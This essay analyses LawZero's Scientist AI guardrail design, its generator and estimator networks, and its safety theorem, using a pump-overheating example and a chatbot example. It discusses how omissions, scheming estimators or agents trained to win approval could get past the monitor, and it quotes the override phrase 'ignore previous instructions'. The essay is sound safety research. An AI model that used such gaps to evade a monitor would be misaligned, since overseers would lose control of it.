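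In their July 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe a network called the Explainer, which proposes a few statements that might help to answer a question. A second network, the Predictor, judges whether those statements are true and also answers the question. LawZero's overview, *The Scientist AI*, calls these networks the generator and the estimator. Complete causal models still define which answers are correct, but the system doesn't have to write one out for each question.

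The change removes one way the generator can influence the result. The 2025 design weighted each theory by how often the generator proposed it, so a generator that proposed the dirt theory nine times out of ten would have made that theory look more probable. In the 2026 design, proposing a theory repeatedly only makes the estimator judge the same statement repeatedly, which should give the same probability each time.

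### One query, step by step

In his ICLR 2026 talk, *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, Bengio suggested using the system as a monitor that rejects dangerous inputs or outputs of untrusted AI agents. For example, it might have to estimate the risk that the main pump overheats if an agent switches off the backup for an hour.

1. The system writes the context as labelled statements. A temperature reading counts as a fact. A line in the maintenance log becomes a record that the shift engineer wrote, on a certain date, that dirt was blocking the pump.
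2. The estimator can answer straight away, with a single pass through its network. Bengio and colleagues compare this with human intuition, which is fast but may contradict itself.
3. For a more careful answer, the Explainer proposes a few statements, such as "dirt in the cooling water causes the failures". It can also propose how they depend on each other, for instance as a chain.
4. The estimator gives the probability that each statement is true. A random draw with that probability makes the statement true or false for this round.
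5. The estimator gives the probability of overheating, assuming the context and the truth values from step 4.
6. The system repeats steps 3 to 5 with fresh draws, and possibly other statements, and averages the results. It can show the statements to the user as an explanation.
7. The scaffold, ordinary code around the networks, decides what to do with the answer.

In the 2026 paper, the scaffold also checks whether the answer is safe to release. The estimator gives two probabilities of harm, one if the system releases the answer and one if it withholds it. The scaffold compares them as log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), and the system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least a set amount. A rise from 1% to 2% is an increase of about 0.70 in log-odds. If announcing the answer could itself change the outcome, the scaffold looks for a number that the estimator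 would still give after accounting for the announcement.

With one proposed statement z and many draws, the average in step 6 approaches

P(z | x) · P(y | x, z) + P(not z | x) · P(y | x, not z)

where x is the context and y is overheating. If z blames dirt and load is the only alternative, this is ½ · 0.02 + ½ · 0.40, or 0.21, as before.

### The 2025 argument against hidden agendas

The 2025 paper relies on the length prior and on a shortage of computing capacity to keep hidden agendas out of the system. The length prior works well against a harmful clause in a theory. Suppose somebody adds "but not while the backup is off" to theory B, which blames load. The new version fits every record as well as B does, since both pumps were always running, but it puts the risk at 0.02 instead of 0.40. If the clause takes ten bits, the factor of 1,024 leaves the new version with about a thousandth of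 B's weight, and it lowers the average only from 0.2100 to 0.2099. (The figures are illustrative.)

But the prior doesn't constrain the scorer, which is a network. A scorer that overrates the new version by ten bits, or 6.9 nats, cancels the whole penalty without making any theory longer.

Limited capacity does constrain networks, but it does little to prevent a mere shift in scores. The argument is also hard to reconcile with another claim by Bengio and colleagues, that Scientist AI becomes safer with more computing power. They can reply that even a huge network is short of capacity, since no network can compute the exact posterior. But extra capacity usually brings diminishing returns, so a large network would lose less accuracy than a small one by devoting the same amount of capacity to a scheme.

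In 2026, Bengio and colleagues added that the posterior can include a theory about a malicious agent without being malicious. If the data supported such a theory, an honest estimator would predict that the agent does harm, and the guardrail would block more actions. This is a good answer for agents that a theory describes as part of the world. They treat a scheme in the estimator's own parameters differently, as a departure from the posterior. Their safety theorem rests on a separate argument that dangerous departures are rare among networks of similar accuracy.

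### Why LawZero would leave the generator free

*The Scientist AI* bases its case on an account of agency in which a system is an agent to the extent that it has intelligence, goals and affordances (actions open to it). Removing any one of these should greatly reduce the danger. The estimator is meant to be highly intelligent, but it can only output probabilities, and its training should give it no goals. The generator may acquire goals, but its proposals affect the answer only through the estimator's judgements. The overview therefore concludes that "it does not matter if the SAI sometimes generates misleading or self-serving arguments", provided that the system can evaluate them neutrally.

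It compares the two networks to the powerful prover and the weak but trustworthy verifier of an interactive proof. The comparison holds for false statements, which a good estimator should reject, but not for silence. If the prover says nothing, the verifier accepts nothing, whereas the estimator gives an answer whatever the generator proposes. A footnote also compares the networks to the police and a court that impartially judges the charges they bring. Such a court can dismiss a false charge, but it never hears about crimes that the police leave out.

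If the estimator matched the posterior exactly, LawZero would be right even about omissions, because the formula above holds for any statement z. Suppose the generator proposes only the statement about dirt. The risk if that statement is false already includes load and every other explanation. Even an irrelevant statement, such as "the pump is green", leads to the right answer, since the risk is 0.21 whether it is true or false. An average over theories lacks this protection because it leaves out any theory the generator omits. Moving from theories to true-or-false statements is therefore an improvement, but the benefit depends on how closely the estimator matches the posterior.

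### What the estimator's neutrality depends on

Requirement 3.34 of the July paper makes the posterior the only target of training. Training minimises a quantity J, which is zero if the estimator gives the posterior probability for every question and positive otherwise. The paper specifies J by this property, without giving a formula. Since nobody can compute the posterior to compare it with the estimator's answers, J would have to work indirectly, by penalising probabilities that conflict with the records or with each other. The posterior can be wrong if the data are poor, but Bengio and colleagues call it honest because it does not depend on what anyone does with the answers.

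Consequence invariance restricts how training reaches that target. The network starts with random parameters, which are very unlikely to contain a coherent goal, and ideally ends at a neutral posterior. In between, feedback about the effects of its answers could train it to prefer some outcomes. The estimator still has to learn to predict those effects, or it would be useless as a guardrail. Bengio and colleagues suggest splitting J into two parts. One part fits the network's beliefs about the past to the records. The other trains the network to use those beliefs to answer questions about the future, but blocks the resulting corrections from changing the beliefs themselves.

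The effects of released answers may enter a later dataset as ordinary observations, but they must not influence the current training run. This rule does not cover a developer's choices between runs. If a developer abandons one version because customers disliked how often it blocked their agents, and trains another with different settings, the developer is selecting networks by their consequences even if each run obeys the rule.

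The third requirement is that claims be labelled by source. Bengio called this the "truthification pipeline" in 2025, and the 2026 papers call it contextualization. Only direct measurements, the output of computations and proven statements count as facts. Every other claim is recorded as something a certain source said at a certain time, and that record is true even if the claim is false. *The Scientist AI* gives the example of an internet flooded with texts saying that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would learn to repeat this, while a network trained on labelled data would learn more about the people who write such texts. Users would then ask questions in the form reserved for facts, to find out what is probably true instead of what a person would say.

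Labelling should also help protect the system against instructions embedded in text, because "ignore previous instructions" becomes a record that somebody wrote those words. Bengio and colleagues have specified what the labelling must achieve but not an algorithm for it, and they accept that attackers might target the labeller. They don't plan to start from an existing language model, since it would already have learned from unlabelled text.

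One difficulty is that outside mathematics and the sciences nearly all data are claims, so a network would see few examples in the form reserved for facts and might treat "X is true" as another way of writing "people say X". The authors reply that during training the estimator will constantly have to judge whether the claims in its records are true, and that these judgments will be used to explain why people made the claims. They also expect facts to explain more than claims do. If a compound has a certain property, that one fact accounts for reports by many laboratories, which would otherwise each need a separate explanation. But they describe this as a premise that still needs empirical testing.

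The estimator also has to use words in their ordinary sense. The July paper calls this semantic anchoring and expects it to come from the reuse of words in many contexts, though the leakage in concept models gives some reason to doubt this. The paper also argues that a private meaning would take extra description length, so it would have to improve predictions enough to make up for it. When a listener asked which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio named drift in the meaning of the statements and said he couldn't completely rule it out. He suggested comparing how the estimator uses words with how a normal language model does. The July paper proposes further tests, such as checking whether answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation.

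### Statements that nobody proposes

With an imperfect estimator, the choice of statements can change the answer. The illustrative figures below compare an exact estimator with one that leaves out load unless a statement mentions it. On the assumption that dirt is not the cause, the second estimator bases its estimate on minor faults and puts the risk at 0.06 instead of 0.40.

| Statement the generator proposes | Exact estimator | Estimator that overlooks load |
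|---|---|---|
| none (direct answer) | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| "The pump is green" | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| "Dirt causes the failures" | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| "Load causes the failures" | 0.21 | 0.21 |

A guardrail with a threshold of 0.05 would allow the action in the first three cases. None of the generator's statements is false, and the estimator would have evaluated the missing statement correctly if it had received it. Drawing more sets of statements doesn't help if none of them mentions load.

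LawZero can't dismiss this estimator as unrealistic, because the Explainer is meant to help with this very weakness. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a mathematical conjecture, where a good proof sketch may allow much more confidence than a direct guess. If a helpful sketch can improve the answer, leaving it out can make the answer worse, so a generator has influence wherever it is useful.

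Training should reduce the problem, because J penalises contradictions and would push an estimator that gives 0.04 by one route and 0.21 by another to bring the two answers together. But this only works if the generator proposes the statement about load during training on such a question. Otherwise, the first three routes agree perfectly and there is nothing to correct. The paper also requires training to give questions about harm a guaranteed minimum weight, which ensures that these questions come up but doesn't ensure that the generator proposes the relevant statements with them.

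*The Scientist AI* describes a case similar to the two pump theories. When two theories fit all past observations equally well, the system should average over both, with no preference for an experiment that would decide between them. This is the right policy for a neutral predictor. But if one of the theories is missing, no one can tell from the data, since the other explains the data just as well.

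### Requirement 4.6 and the rule for tools

The July paper does restrict the generator in one respect. Under Requirement 4.6, if a question involves a record of someone's claim, the generator must include the truth of that claim among the statements it proposes. This is mainly meant to give the estimator practice in judging facts, but it also prevents some omissions.

How much this requirement prevents depends on where the claim appears. If the context of the pump question includes a note in which the engineer blames load, the Explainer has to propose "load causes the failures", and the estimated risk is 0.21. If the note is only in the training data, the estimator will have evaluated the claim during training, but the Explainer doesn't have to propose it when the guardrail checks the pump. If nobody wrote that load might be the cause, the requirement has no effect. Unusual actions are the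 most likely to involve hazards that nobody has described.

A designer could extend the requirement by having fixed code search the records for every claim about the equipment, and add them to the list of statements, before any question about harm is answered. That would cover the second case to the extent that the search worked. It would take more computing time, and the third case would still need a source of new ideas, such as a rival proposer.

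Scientist AI may need to search databases, run simulations or execute code, and a network may learn to choose among these tools. In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues would allow a tool only if it makes the answer to the current question more accurate. The success of any learned component that selects tools should be measured by improvement in J, never by an effect in the world. New documents must also go through source labelling before the estimator receives them.

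This removes one source of hidden agency. A tool selector rewarded for keeping the factory running might learn not to look up the motor's load limit, and training on J gives it no incentive to avoid the lookup. But training on J may also give it little incentive to look up the limit. Dirt and load explain the records equally well, so looking up the limit would not improve the fit to any of them. It would improve the answer about an hour without the backup, but training has no correct answer to check that one against.

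The 2026 works also differ on how free the generator is. In the overview, only the estimator has to meet the high standard of neutrality. In the July paper, Q(y | x), the symbol for the estimator's answer, normally stands for the full prediction, including any average over the Explainer's statements. On that reading, the training requirements apply to the two networks together, and an omission that changes the answer counts as an error that J should penalise. This version of the design is safer, but it no longer leaves the generator free, and it doesn't specify how training would find the omission.

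### Eliciting latent knowledge

A network may represent information internally that doesn't appear in its answers. Extracting it is the problem researchers call eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). For example, the estimator's internal calculations might correctly track the load on the motor while its stated probabilities don't take the load into account. Critics could therefore object that honest-looking answers show nothing about what the network represents internally.

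Bengio and colleagues reply that the design makes much of the reasoning explicit. The Explainer must list the hidden facts an answer relies on, the estimator must assign each a probability, and these probabilities affect the answer. A plausible explanation that doesn't support its conclusion would be inconsistent with other probabilities and increase J. If an answer depends on a scheming agent that the network can describe in words, they expect a description of the agent to appear among the proposed statements, where auditors can find it.

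The last part of this reply requires a cooperative generator. If LawZero accepts a generator that may mislead, then the generator not mentioning a scheming agent is weak evidence that none exists. Auditors could sample many explanations or use a second generator, but then they would be relying on something other than the original generator.

The statements also don't have to carry all the information, although the overview calls them an information bottleneck. In step 5 the estimator receives the full context as well as the truth values, so its answer can depend on details of the context that no statement mentions. A direct answer uses no statements at all. Information leaked even through the stricter bottleneck of the concept models.

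The authors acknowledge that ELK is "not fully resolved", since some internal representations may have no equivalent in words. The hidden optimiser they name as a remaining concern could use these representations. They argue that their safety guarantees don't need a complete solution, because such an optimiser would have to make many coordinated errors to be dangerous.

In his 2025 talk, Bengio made the more limited claim that the system may withhold what it knows but, with enough data and computing power, will not lie. He imagines an estimator that classifies statements as true, false or unknown. It might answer "unknown" when it knows more, but its "true" and "false" answers should be reliable because training would have penalised confident mistakes.

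A claim about future harm isn't yet true or false, so he would ask about the probability of harm instead. The statement "the posterior risk of overheating is below 0.05" is already true or false, because the data and the prior determine that risk. A guardrail could release the action only if the estimator confidently accepts that statement. An answer of "unknown" blocks the action, so withholding judgment is harmless for a guardrail.

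This would solve the pump problem if the estimator allowed for the possibility that it had overlooked something. But an estimator that doesn't account for load may assign a risk of 0.04 with high confidence. The guarantee applies in the limit of unlimited training, and Bengio and colleagues note that after any finite amount, the estimator may still be overconfident on some rare questions. They compare this to well-established scientific theories that fail when an experiment reaches untested conditions, and an hour without the backup pump is such a condition.

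### Experimental evidence

Neither of LawZero's two 2026 papers reports an experiment on the design. *The Scientist AI* says that the work is under way and the team will evaluate each component at increasing scales. The July paper leaves for future work the empirical validation of source labelling and the estimator's caution, and tests of the paper's assumptions about meaning. It also suggests an intermediate experiment, in which researchers would further train an existing language model on labelled data with the new objective. Comparing the result with the original model could show whether the method improves safety and reasoning.

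*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026), an independent study, tested how well current language models satisfy the formula behind the averaging. It gave seven leading models short sets of records and asked for each probability in the formula in a separate conversation. In one example, several news sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the proposed statement is that one of them is careful. The correct probability of closure is 0.307. Averaging over whether the statement is true gives the same figure: 0.258 · 0.114 + 0.742 · 0.374 = 0.307.

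Potash compared each model's direct answer with the average of its answers about the statement. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most consistent, with mean gaps of 0.08 and 0.12 in log-odds, or less than two percentage points. The mean gaps were 0.26 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5. The gaps were largest for claims that had several linked parts and evidence described only in words, where these two models reached 0.64 and 0.80. A gap of 0.64 is roughly the difference between a 9% risk and a 5% risk, so it could change whether a guardrail allows an action.

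Some gaps were only noise and changed when Potash reworded the question. But for Haiku, Gemini and DeepSeek V4-Pro, a substantial part of the gaps remained in every wording. These lasting gaps differed from question to question, so no fixed correction would remove them. Longer reasoning didn't help either.

The results also cast doubt on how much averaging over statements helps without special training. Depending on the model, the average was closer to the truth than the direct answer in only 39% to 49% of cases. When the two differed widely, Gemini's average was closer in 64% of cases and Haiku's in 28%.

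But within each model, answers with gaps above 0.5 had two to five times the error of answers with gaps below 0.1. A guardrail could therefore compare the results of both routes and withhold its answer when the gap is large, without knowing the correct probability. This check would not catch the estimator that overlooks load, because its direct answer and its average over the statement about dirt are both 0.04.

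LawZero's objective is supposed to train such gaps away, but none of the seven models had that training. Potash also chose the statements in advance, so the study doesn't measure what a biased generator could do. Some of its questions come with two alternative statements. To test a biased generator, researchers could prepare many true-or-false statements for each question, let a generator choose the ones that lead to the lowest estimate of harm, and measure how far the estimate falls. If the fall shrank towards zero as training on LawZero's objective continued, that would be good evidence that the generator can be left free.

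## Whether Scientist AI's safety bound covers errors shared across answers

A generator that can sway the answers is less worrying if training almost never produces a harmful generator. Bengio argued in his 2025 talk that predictors with their own goals are an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors. In July 2026, he and his colleagues developed this idea into Theorem 5.26 of their paper, which puts an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. How low the bound is depends on whether a dangerous predictor needs many separate errors or only one error shared by many answers.

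### The theorem in five steps

1. Designers describe a harmful event and set a limit on how much the system may raise its log-odds, compared with a system that withholds every answer. A predictor is dangerous if its use behind the guardrail would exceed the limit. The exact posterior determines the size of the increase, whatever the predictor itself estimates.
2. The theorem sorts all possible predictors into loss bands. Each band covers a narrow range of the training loss J, so its members disagree with the posterior by about the same total amount.
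3. Before training, networks have random parameters. In each band, some fraction of these networks is dangerous. The largest of these fractions is R_shell.
4. Training can change the fractions. The enrichment factor C_bad limits the change: at no point in training is the dangerous fraction of any band more than C_bad times its starting value.
5. At every point in training, the probability of a dangerous predictor is therefore at most C_bad · R_shell.

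Suppose there are two bands of predictors. At the start, one predictor in a million is dangerous in the first band and one in ten million in the second, and training multiplies these fractions by at most 50. R_shell is then 10^−6, and the dangerous fraction in either band can't exceed 0.005% after training. The overall probability can't exceed 0.005% either, however the training runs divide between the bands. The proof is the same calculation for any number of bands.

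The theorem compares networks of similar accuracy within each band. Without bands, we could infer little about trained networks from a fraction for all untrained ones, because training moves networks from high loss to low loss.

### What is proved and what is assumed

Bengio and colleagues say the theorem is simple algebra once you accept the limit on enrichment. Formally, they require only that C_bad be finite and that training never produce predictors that were impossible at the start. But the bound is useful only if the product of R_shell and C_bad is small. If R_shell is 10^−6 and C_bad is a million, the bound is 1, which is true of any probability and so gives no assurance of safety.

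The paper gives reasons to expect both factors to be small but does not prove it, and it acknowledges that neither can be computed directly in practice. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, describes the result as a mathematical argument that the danger is extremely small under clearly stated conditions. This is accurate, but one of those conditions is that the two factors are small.

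R_shell is especially hard to check in the low-loss bands, which matter most. Networks with random parameters are almost never as accurate as trained ones, so drawing networks at random is not a practical way to find examples in these bands. The definition is still valid because it requires only that such networks have nonzero probability.

The exact posterior must also be safe when used with the guardrail, and the paper assumes this separately. A guardrail that checks one answer at a time can let small risks accumulate. If it allows any increase below 0.1 in the log-odds of harm, and each of 100 answers adds 0.05, the total increase can reach 5. That would raise a risk of 0.01% to about 1.5%.

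Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result for readers who doubt the limit on enrichment. With enough computing power, the predictor's answers approach the posterior, so using the predictor becomes as safe as using the posterior. This result needs no assumption about rare predictors, but it holds only in the limit, so it gives no assurance about a network that stops training earlier.

### Ten thousand judgements about a chatbot

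The paper illustrates R_shell with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The harmful event is severe harm to a number of initially healthy users, which the chatbot would cause gradually over many conversations. Suppose this takes 100 critical turns with each of 100 users, and the guardrail has to misjudge every one of them as safe. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all 10,000 is

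0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

Bengio and colleagues stress that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. R_shell is the actual fraction of dangerous predictors, whatever causes their errors, so a hidden optimiser, an ordinary mistake and a missing hazard all count if they lead to the same harm. The theorem therefore still holds when answers share an error, but R_shell may be much larger.

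Suppose that one predictor in a million has an Explainer, the network that proposes statements, that always omits the same hazard, such as users becoming dependent on the chatbot. Suppose also that this omission is enough to flip all 10,000 judgements. The dangerous fraction is then at least 10^−6, however rare the other ways of making these errors are. (These figures, like those in the following table, are illustrative.)

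Tests of single judgements wouldn't reveal the difference, because the fault raises the error rate for each judgement only from 1% to about 1.0001%. The fault doesn't have to be perfectly reliable either. If the omission flips each judgement with a probability of 99.9%, independently of the others, all 10,000 judgements are wrong in about 4.5 predictors per 100 billion.

More generally, the number of independent causes matters, not the number of errors. In this table, each cause is present in 1% of predictors and flips every judgement that depends on it.

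| Independent causes | Judgements per cause | Fraction with all 10,000 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 10^−20,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10^−200 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10^−20 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10^−2 |

The paper's appendix uses a similar quantity, the harm coordination dimension, which it defines as the effective number of independent deviations that must occur together. The main text gives the number of critical false judgements as an example of this dimension. For the chatbot with the missing hazard, there are 10,000 false judgements but only one independent deviation.

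LawZero says in its press release that serious harm would require coordinated, sustained dishonesty across many separate answers. This leaves out errors shared across answers, which can arise without any dishonesty because the same network helps to produce all of them.

### Errors that point in the same direction

The appendix supports the expectation of rarity with geometry. Think of a predictor's departures from the posterior as a direction in a space with roughly one dimension for each question. Predictors in the same band have about the same total error, so they lie roughly on the surface of a sphere. Suppose that harm depends on m of the d dimensions. If every direction is equally likely, the harmful dimensions contain on average a share m/d of the squared error. The probability that they contain a larger share, v, is at most

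exp(−(d/2) · D), where D = v · ln(v / (m/d)) + (1 − v) · ln((1 − v) / (1 − m/d))

With a million dimensions, of which 10,000 are harmful, the average share is 1%, and the probability of a share of 2% or more is below 10^−849. With 100 dimensions, of which one is harmful, the average is also 1%, but the same formula only limits that probability to 0.82, which is almost no protection. How rare such a share is therefore depends on how many independent ways predictors differ. That number may be far smaller than the number of questions, since the same parameters produce every answer.

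Bengio and colleagues concede in Remark B.4 and the text before it that the exponent "can collapse" if harmful deviations line up with flat directions of the loss that many predictors share. A direction is flat if moving along it hardly changes the loss. Omitting load in the pump example could be such a direction, since it doesn't increase the loss on the records. If harmful deviations substantially increase the loss, Bengio and colleagues expect the spherical estimate to be reasonable or even too cautious.

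The estimator can have a shared fault too. The guardrail compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it, so an estimator that ignores the effects of releasing answers would never trigger it, however high the risk is. Networks whose probabilities all start near 50% would behave this way. The appendix suggests that starting near 50% makes false reassurance rarer, which is true for a guardrail with a fixed threshold but not for one that compares the two risks.

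Untrained networks may be too inaccurate for their answers to cause harm, and nobody would deploy them. But R_shell is the largest fraction in any band, so a common fault in a high-loss band can spoil the bound for accurate predictors as well. A sharper version in the appendix avoids this by treating each band separately and weighting it by how often training reaches it. It limits the dangerous fraction of a band to

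exp(K + K₀ + ln N − d · Ψ)

where d · Ψ measures how rare one harmful pattern of errors is, N is the number of such patterns, K₀ allows for a random start that favours them, and K allows for training that favours them. With d · Ψ in the tens of thousands, K could be large without doing much damage. If a shared fault already affects one predictor in a million at the start, an increase of 13.8 in K is enough to bring the bound up to 1.

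In Potash's study of current language models, a bias common to all questions accounted for at most a sixth of the squared lasting gap between direct and averaged answers for six of the seven models. This supports the view that most errors are not shared across answers. But the biases were larger within one type of question. On claims with several linked parts and evidence described only in words, Gemini 3.8 Flash's direct answers were lower than its averaged ones by 0.32 in log-odds on average. A shift of that size would lower a risk estimate of 9% to about 6.7%.

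The gaps measure inconsistency, not distance from the truth. If a harm depends mostly on one type of question, an average over all questions may hide the shared error.

### How far the authors' replies reach

One reply is that shared errors are dangerous only if they lower the estimated risk of harmful actions, which most omissions don't do. If the Explainer leaves out a safeguard, for instance, the estimated risk rises and the guardrail becomes stricter. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that when words drift from their ordinary meaning, the drift is dangerous only if it consistently favours the harmful event.

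This reduces the number of dangerous omissions, but the remaining ones don't need a series of coincidences to cause errors in the same direction. Omitting a real hazard lowers the estimated risk wherever that hazard matters. If developers train the monitored agent to get its actions approved by the guardrail, it will tend to find actions that are dangerous because of the missing hazard, just as program searches found loopholes in evaluators. The paper excludes adversarial queries from its guarantee.

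Another reply is that training gives no signal towards harm, because consequence invariance removes any reward for the effects of released answers. This is a good reason to expect few predictors that aim at harm, but training can still favour an omission. If theories about load are rare in the data and don't improve the fit, many training runs may produce an Explainer that never proposes them. Suppose one predictor in a million has this fault at the start, and one in ten of the trained predictors in the same band has it. C_bad is then at least 100,000, although nothing in training rewarded harm. Bengio and colleagues allow for such accidental connections and expect them to be weak. That expectation is harder to accept for omissions than for elaborate schemes, because the data can cause an omission directly.

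Requirement 5.17 is the most relevant reply. It makes the loss a weighted average over questions and guarantees a minimum weight for questions about harm, including every question whose released answer could change the probability of the harmful event. This should make dangerous directions less flat. Suppose questions about harm get 10% of the weight and one in a hundred of them depends on the missing hazard. If the predictor reports a risk of 0.04 where the posterior gives 0.21, it loses about 0.19 nats on each of these questions, so the average loss rises by

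0.10 · 0.01 · 0.19 = 0.00019 nats

If J were exactly this average excess loss, training that brought J below 0.00019 would rule out the fault, because no other question can have a negative loss to offset it. At a higher loss, the requirement would move faulty predictors to a higher band without making them rare there, so it wouldn't rule out the fault.

In practice, the 0.19 nats are hard to measure, because a working version of J may assign no penalty if the Explainer also omits the hazard during training. Requirement 5.17 therefore protects against omissions only if the loss can detect them without the omitted statement.

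### Whether the bound covers the Explainer

As the paper is written, the bound covers the Explainer, because Q normally means the full prediction. Bengio and colleagues define the guardrail, the dangerous predictors and the training process in terms of Q, and the theorem doesn't restrict Q to the estimator. A predictor is therefore dangerous if its full prediction is dangerous, even if the estimator is correct about every statement it receives.

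The paper treats a predictor as a function that gives one fixed probability for each question, but an average over a few randomly chosen statements varies from one attempt to the next. Engineers could fix the random choices in advance or draw enough statements to make the variation negligible, but neither change would make the average account for a hazard that the Explainer never proposes.

The bound covers the Explainer only if every condition of the theorem holds for both networks together. The paper doesn't specify how the Explainer is trained, but that training would need at least four properties for the bound to apply.

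- The effects of released answers must not influence it. Developers couldn't reward the Explainer for explanations that customers find convincing, even if the estimator's training followed every rule.
- Its loss must detect omissions, including those that matter only in situations that the records don't contain.
- It must not make harmful omissions much more common among predictors of similar loss. This is a demanding condition, since networks that learn to sample often miss some of the possibilities for reasons unrelated to harm.
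- The Explainer in use must be the one from that training. If a developer later replaces it with a faster model, the full prediction changes, and a bound on the original pair no longer applies.

The theorem therefore can't by itself support LawZero's plan to leave the generator unrestricted. Either the bound applies only to the estimator and doesn't cover harmful omissions, or it applies to both networks and the generator has to meet the same conditions as the estimator.

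### How to look for shared faults

In Remark 5.29, Bengio and colleagues propose a way to test whether R_shell is small. Researchers would independently train many networks from different random starting parameters to see which loss bands they occupy. They would then search narrow bands for dangerous predictors, especially where trained networks gather. Finding many dangerous predictors in one band would refute the claim that they are rare.

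The paper doesn't apply this protocol to omissions, but researchers could. They would need an artificial world small enough to compute the exact posterior, with a hazard that the training records neither confirm nor exclude. They could then train 300 pairs of networks on the same records and ask each pair 10,000 questions whose answers depend on the hazard. If 1% of the judgements are wrong and the errors are independent, nearly every pair will make between 70 and 130 errors. If instead 1% of the pairs omit the hazard every time and the others make no mistakes, the average is still 100 errors per pair, but about three pairs will get all 10,000 questions wrong.

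Researchers could then swap the Explainers between faulty and sound pairs. If the errors move with the Explainer, the fault is probably in the Explainer. If they stay with the estimator, the estimator is failing to use a statement it receives. Repeating the experiment with fewer mentions of the hazard in the records would show whether training makes the omission more common. The appendix suggests a related test for C_bad, of whether gradients or other quantities available to the training algorithm predict which networks in a band are dangerous.

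A test of this size would still miss rare faults. If none of 300 pairs has the fault, researchers can conclude with 95% confidence only that it affects fewer than about 1% of trained pairs. To show that it affects fewer than one in a million, they would need about three million pairs without the fault.

A deliberate search could find rare faults sooner. Researchers could start from a sound pair and adjust the Explainer until it omits the hazard, while keeping the loss in the same band. Success would prove that the loss allows the omission, but wouldn't show how often training produces it. Bengio and colleagues suggest estimating how common such networks are with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds noise to training so that the parameters keep moving among low-loss networks. This method could reach accurate networks that random draws would almost never produce, but it could also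 miss a small group of faulty ones. Bengio and colleagues accept that such tests can refute the claim that R_shell is small but can't confirm it.
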